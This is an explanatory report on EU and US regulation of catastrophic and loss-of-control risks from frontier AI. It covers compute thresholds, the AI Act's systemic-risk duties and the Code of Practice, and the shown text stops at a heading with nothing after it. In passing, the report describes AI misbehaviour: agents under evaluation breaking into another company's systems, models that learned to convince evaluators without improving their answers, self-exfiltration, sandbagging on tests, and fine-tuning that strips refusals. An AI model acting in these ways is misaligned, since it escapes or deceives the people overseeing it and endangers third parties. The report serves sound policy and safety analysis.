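# How the European Union and the United States regulate catastrophic and loss-of-control risks from frontier AI

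## What risks are these rules about, and who makes the rules?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, codes and official agreements that govern the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. In both the European Union and the United States, it addresses the risk of very large-scale harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that escapes the control of the people who run it. As of early December 2026, the EU has a binding statute, the AI Act, and has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August. The United States has no comparable federal statute. It has presidential orders, voluntary agreements between the White House and the companies, binding laws in a few states, and bills in Congress.

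### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Such models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. Developers build them using deep learning. In this method, a network with a vast number of adjustable values processes huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm corrects the values whenever the network makes a mistake. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

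This is awkward for a legislator who wants to regulate only the dangerous models. Danger depends on what a model can do, and people often find that out only after training, or even after release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Legislators have therefore settled on something a developer can work out in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model, and its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is a total and not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example: one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at its rated speed for a week. At that rate the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations amounts to roughly a thousand such chips running for a year, and the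 10^26 that American rules have used amounts to roughly ten thousand. (Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.)

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using this measure. Experiments have shown that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, a pattern known as "scaling laws", and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a weaker model, so developers gain little by cheating. Because compute costs money, a high threshold excludes small firms.

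Training compute is still only a rough proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations every year, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less reliable guide. Regulators also have to decide which compute to count. Developers refine models after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these refinements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They nonetheless advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning at that time usually took about 1% as much compute. That advice is now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, capability gains were coming increasingly from work after the main run and from letting models compute for longer while in use. The AI Act's recitals count refinement before release, but a measure of training compute leaves out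 computing done while a model is in use.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter. Under their proposal, a company that crosses one would have to notify the authorities and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute is too far removed from risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

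### Misuse and loss of control

Regulators are concerned with two kinds of harm. In the first, a person uses a model to cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or through cyberattacks, and the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They add that it is hard to tell how much the practical difficulty of making such weapons still holds people back. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use such models in their operations.

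In the second family of risks, the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Researchers call such a model misaligned, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Developers may train the model toward a badly chosen target. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers any better. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

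A misaligned model becomes a danger when people cannot correct it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a model that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that models will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

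In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not yet cause loss of control as they define it. In September the UN-appointed panel, which Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs, found that the three conditions had all been met at once over the summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident was stopped, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but the incident makes the February judgement a poor guide to current systems.

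The agents in that case were still being tested, which shows why internal use matters. Internal use means that a developer runs a model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever doing so. Release is a natural point for rules on misuse by outsiders to take effect, because outsiders can't use the model before then unless they steal it. But a model can evade its supervisors without being released, and inside the company it may have the means to do damage, such as large amounts of computing power, permission to run code, and a part in the company's own AI research. A law that applies only from release would not cover this risk.

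The EU and the United States use different terms for these risks. The EU's term, "systemic risk", means large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it covers both families of risk. (Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy.) American statutes use the term "catastrophic risk", which they define by a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage from one incident.

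### Company safety frameworks

Companies had started writing rules for themselves before any of these laws applied. A company safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve frameworks as they stood that December. A typical framework begins with capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is the point at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Developers then test their models against the threshold, for example with questions devised by biologists or trials of how much better novices do with the model's help. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer tightens security to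 prevent theft of the model and restricts what users can get from it. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, at which it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model, so its framework covers some internal use. All twelve frameworks provide for safeguards on deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

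### Who can bind whom

A company's framework is a promise that the company can change. The public instruments differ in who makes them and whether companies must follow them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Companies, directly, in every member state | AI Act (2024) |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's AI Office | Nobody by itself; a company can sign it to show that it complies with the regulation | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) |
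| US executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute already gives the president that power | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
| US state statute | A state's legislature and governor | Companies within the state's legal reach | California's SB 53 (2025) |
| Bill | Members of a legislature | Nobody, unless it becomes law | FRONTIER Act, in the US House |
| Voluntary accord | Governments and companies | Nobody, in law | White House accord (September 2026) |

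The rules a company must follow depend more on where it does business than on where it is based. A Californian developer that offers its model in the EU must follow the AI Act there, and may also have to follow the laws of California and New York. Congress could override, or preempt, those state laws by passing a valid federal statute.

Executive orders are the easiest of these instruments to overrate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order in force gives federal agencies tasks and deadlines but only asks companies to submit new models for review. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was able to require reports from companies because it relied on an older statute, the Defense Production Act. A president can also withdraw a predecessor's orders, and President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110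 on his first day back in office in January 2025.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in early December, but one of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that its sponsors have circulated for comment. Voluntary commitments can carry more weight than their name suggests. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making them, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

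### From the first promises to the end of 2024

The American rules began as voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023, one of which was to test their models before release. The British government asked developers to publish their safety policies before the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park that autumn, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to notify the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests.

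The second summit, in Seoul, made company safety frameworks an international norm. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would deem intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below that level. The companies also undertook to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", as quoted in an earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four more companies joined later, but by December 2025 METR could find only twelve published frameworks.

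The EU had meanwhile gone straight to legislation. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the largest models were to apply a year later. A provider that used more than 10^25 operations to train a model would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California came close to a binding law in the same months. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.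 They would also have had to be able to switch those models off. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen their work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill for selecting models by cost and number of computations. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public "a false sense of security", and that large models would face strict standards even when performing the most basic functions. Both objections have some force, though the first is a reason to widen the law and the second a reason to narrow it. Defenders of compute thresholds concede the point about small models but reply that a filter can be useful without catching everything. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and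 that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, the state would convene a group of experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help develop "workable guardrails".

Public attention rose sharply in 2026, after models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and industry leaders joined those warning about the pace of development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the industry leaders' warnings. In an NBC exit poll that November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

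## Which models does the EU AI Act cover, and what must their providers do?

The EU's binding rules for frontier developers are in Chapter V of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. They apply to the "provider" of a model, the company or other body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some documentation and transparency duties. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers.

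The articles leave several important terms unclear, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify many of them. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### General-purpose models

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. Nobody could list all those tasks, so the Commission applies a rough test. A model probably qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. That much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network)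 on a large dataset.

Evidence of what a model can do overrides the test. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, while a smaller model is general-purpose if it performs many different tasks well. Frontier language models easily qualify as general-purpose.

The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is less clear how the Act treats a model that its developer uses only internally.

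### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

*Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Measuring this directly would require agreed benchmarks, which the Commission can set in a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under a power in the statute. Meanwhile, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

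For ordinary "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission accepts a rule of thumb for estimating that figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is

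6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This estimate is well above the EU threshold but only about a third of the 10^26 that US state laws use to define a frontier model. The model's provider would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU, even though the model is too small to count as a frontier model under those state laws. The Commission allows a 30% error in the estimate, but even 2.5 × 10^25 would be above the EU threshold.

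Providers may instead calculate from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. By this method, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would need about twelve weeks to train the model in the example.

The European Commission's general rule is that the total includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, or generating publicly available synthetic data. It can also leave out the compute used to train a larger model from which it "distils" a smaller one, an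 exception that has become important to criticism of the threshold.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

*Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second condition usually determines the deadline. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training, but its provider would already have known from its own plans that it would cross the threshold.

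The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must still track the model's compute over its whole lifecycle. In the Commission's view, the lifecycle begins with the main training run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. A provider therefore can't restart the count by giving an improved version a new name.

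In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts of them. The burden of proof is on the provider, and it is harder to meet the further the model is above 10^25, because the Commission takes the size of the excess into account. The provider can cite safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, to show that it is reducing the risk, but the Commission won't accept them as a reason to take the model out of the class.

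The provider must keep meeting the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, training compute, inputs and outputs, benchmark performance, autonomy and access to tools, and reach. Reach is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.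 The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification, and can fine the provider for the failure. It must publish a list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Criticism of the compute threshold

Critics of the threshold have two nearly opposite complaints. The first is that it misses dangerous models, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. If the compute required for a capability halved every year, a capability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in one year would take 10^25 two years later, and new models with that capability would then fall below the threshold. Reasoning at run time adds to the problem because the compute total doesn't include it.

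Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is perhaps the clearest case. The small model can end up considerably stronger than its own training compute would suggest. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 2.7 × 10^24 operations. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated one trillion of those tokens, that took about 8 × 10^23 more, at two operations per parameter per token, and the provider must count these operations if the text is not public. The total is 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold, and it excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model.

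The other complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) described it as a 2023 figure that tens of models would soon surpass. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to relieve local companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Raising the threshold would address this complaint but worsen the first, because more small, efficient models would fall outside the presumption.

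The legislators anticipated some of this, and on paper the Act answers both complaints. The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can rebut if its large model is no longer advanced. The Commission can also use the Annex XIII criteria to designate advanced models that fall below the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art.

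The strength of that answer depends on the Commission, which has been slow to use its power to amend. In February 2026 it made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi found that by April it had still not committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

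Designation also has a weakness, because the Commission must first find the model. In the Commission's view, until it adopts other benchmarks, only the compute threshold (or a large modification of a model already in the class) triggers the duty to notify. A distilled model could therefore match frontier models, and meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, without its provider having to notify the Commission.

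The relative definition also suits some of the risks poorly. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer when competing models improve, but its provider can then argue more strongly that it is no longer among "the most advanced models". The Commission could still reject that argument or designate the model because of its reach, but the text doesn't require it to do either.

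### What the law counts as a systemic risk

Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products and companies that rely on the model. The definition does not mention weapons or loss of control.

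Recital 110 names more specific risks, including intentional misuse and unintended problems of control that arise when a model is not aligned with human intent. It also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty by itself. Parliament and the Council were therefore clearly concerned about loss of control, but the binding articles refer only to "systemic risks" in general.

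### Ordinary duties and systemic-risk duties

The ordinary duties are in *Article 53* of the European Commission's consolidated text. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also supply information to companies that want to build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties help regulators and customers understand a model but do little to reduce catastrophic risk directly.

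Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document it.
2. **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
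3. **Incident reporting.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay".
4. **Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The second duty is the broadest. Because Article 55 refers to development, the provider has to consider risks that arise before release. The guidelines say that assessment and mitigation must continue throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much or when a provider would have to stop. It calls for testing that reflects the state of the art but does not name any test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns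 these duties into specific commitments, and a provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies with the duties by other adequate means.

The third duty does not define a serious incident. For AI models, the European Commission uses the Act's definition for AI systems, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, including "(self-)exfiltration" of the parameters. Self-exfiltration means a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. On this reading, a provider would have to report self-exfiltration even if nobody had yet been hurt.

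### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The Act exempts providers of these models from some obligations if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

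| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, with a qualifying open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
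| Notification and the four duties of Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

Many models that companies advertise as open do not qualify. For example, the Commission rejects licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. It also rejects charging for access, and it treats showing advertisements to users as a charge if the model is available only on the provider's own site.

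The full set of duties is harder to meet for the most capable open-weight models than for closed ones. A provider cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers or withdraw them after a serious incident, and protecting the weights from theft has little point once they are public. The provider can therefore address systemic risk mainly before release.

### Companies that modify a model

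Thousands of companies adapt models that others have built, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. Under the guidelines, it becomes one if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's compute as an indication of such a change. For the 400-billion-parameter example, a third would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold for a whole new model. If the original model has systemic risk and the company neither knows nor can estimate that model's compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

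A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the one-third compute threshold takes on the notification and Article 55 duties for its version. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough. The threshold makes sense as protection for small companies, but danger does not always increase with the compute spent. Light fine-tuning, far below the threshold, may be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still conclude that such fine-tuning significantly changes the model's systemic risk, but it would have to show this without the presumption that normally applies above the threshold.

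### Companies outside the EU

The Act applies to a provider that places its model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider can do this by offering the model as a download, through a programming interface or cloud service, or as part of a chatbot or app, even free of charge. The guidelines also count a model that a company uses only in its internal processes, if those processes are essential for a product or service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.

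A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. If an American developer supplies its model to another American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU, the developer is normally the model's provider and has a provider's duties. The developer can avoid those duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of the model in the EU, though it then gives up that market. If the other company still sells the app there, that company becomes the model's provider.

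### Models already on the market, and the Digital Omnibus

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this later deadline to a model's entire lifecycle, which includes further development by the same provider. The deadline may therefore also cover an updated version of an old model, but it does not cover a model from a new main training run.

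The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement of the Act began, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Its best-known change postpones the rules for "high-risk AI systems", which are AI applications in sensitive areas and a different legal category from models with systemic risk. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. The postponement gave providers of general-purpose models no extra time. The consolidated text marks no amendments to Articles 51, 52 or 53, so the classification rules, the two-week notice and the ordinary duties have not changed since 2024.

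The changes that affect frontier developers are minor. Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the AI Office is to have exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same corporate group develop both. Previously, this applied only when a single provider developed both. National authorities still supervise some systems, for instance where a sector has its own supervisor. A large developer will therefore more often have the same regulator for its model and the chatbot it builds on that model. Model providers may also, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Commission should also give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though this appears in a recital and depends on the EU budget.

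The Omnibus could also have changed the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep that question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. The Commission can still change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation.

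## What does the EU Code of Practice ask a company to do?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail how a provider can meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, contains the rules on catastrophic harm and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

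### A voluntary code for binding duties

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs. If it signs, it can rely on the Code to show that it complies, and the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company is following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, warns in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that these may be more burdensome and take longer. A company can also opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties those chapters cover.

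UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* overstates this benefit by describing it as a presumption of compliance. The Code's first objective states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still broken the Act. This would be awkward for the Commission to argue about a company that had followed every measure, because both it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate.

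### How experts drafted the Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. Nine of the experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups on systemic risk. The experts began work in October 2024 and wrote three drafts before the final text, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

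The drafters shortened the list of risks that every company must assess. The first draft had six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final list has four and leaves out both of these, but the final text includes discrimination among the examples a company must draw on when it looks for further risks, and the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. The drafters also simplified the structure by dropping performance indicators, which they were still refining alongside the measures in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

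The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They shared the concern that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover too many models, and asked the Commission to reserve the duties for the most advanced ones.

They also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still presented the July 2025 text and mentioned no revision. The AI Office has instead been clarifying how companies should apply the Code, partly through a Signatory Taskforce where it meets the companies that have signed.

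### The ten commitments

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments and breaks them down into more specific measures.

| | Subject | What a signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write down how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and keep the document up to date |
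| 2 | Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model poses and write scenarios for them |
| 3 | Risk analysis | Gather information, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm |
| 4 | Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Reduce the risks from the model's behaviour and use |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access |
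| 7 | Model Report | Explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable |
| 8 | Responsibility | Decide who in the company answers for the risks, and give them the resources they need |
| 9 | Serious incidents | Track and report them, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report |
| 10 | Documentation | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries |

### Four compulsory risks, and how a company finds others

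Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
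- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The company must also look for other risks. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it has to draw on include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and non-human welfare. It then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk, which excludes any risk not specific to high-impact capabilities.

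This check gives the company considerable discretion. For instance, the list of examples includes child sexual abuse material, but a company could argue that much weaker models can already generate it, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. It can't use this argument to avoid assessing cyber offence, because that is one of the four specified risks that a signatory must treat as systemic.

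### Cyber offence, from the first plan to the tests

A company planning a model that it expects to be very good at programming first needs a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a company safety framework. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets or will meet the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. Since the notification is usually due before the main training run, the company has to set its limits on cyber offence before it knows how capable the model will be. This makes it harder for the company to tailor the limits to a finished and very expensive model.

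The company can change the Framework, but it must explain each change in a log and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated Framework within five business days. It must also assess at least once a year whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

For cyber offence, the Framework describes the capability levels that concern the company and, in broad terms, the safeguards it would need at each level. It also includes a forecast of when one of the company's models will pass the highest level any of them has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company also chooses points during development at which it will run quick, often automated, tests, such as every time the training compute doubles.

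**Scenarios.** The company next describes how the model could contribute to a serious cyberattack. In one scenario, criminals with little technical skill might use the model to find an unknown flaw in a power company's software and write code to exploit it. In another, expert hackers who could already do this might use the model to attack a thousand companies at once. Samwald and colleagues include both in their definition of cyber offence, which covers lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing their impact.

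**Evaluation.** To find out how realistic these scenarios are, the company collects information about past attacks and the abilities of similar models, and then tests its own model. For example, it could put the model in a simulated corporate network and see how far it can break in. It could also run an "uplift study", which measures how much better people perform an attack with the model's help than without it. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, so that the company can discover abilities it did not think to look for.

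A model may fail such a test only because the testers made poor use of it. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenarios. If the criminals in the first scenario would give the model hacking tools and several days to work, the company learns little from a one-hour test without tools. Testers must also reduce the chance of "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

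The evaluation team needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because if a model refuses to write attack code, the team can't tell whether it is able to. The team also needs enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The team tests the safeguards separately by trying to get around them. With some exceptions, the company must also have independent external evaluators test the model.

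**Risk modelling and estimation.** The company has to trace the steps from the model's abilities to the harm, because a test score alone is not an estimate of risk. In the power company scenario, the criminals must find a flaw, exploit it, avoid detection and interrupt the electricity supply. A model that is excellent at the first two steps may add little danger if it can't help with the others.

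The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If it put the probability of a successful attack at 2% a year and the damage at 500 million euros, the expected damage would be 10 million euros a year. The Code also allows an estimate in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. That may be more honest when there is little data, but it makes different companies' estimates harder for the AI Office to compare.

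### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

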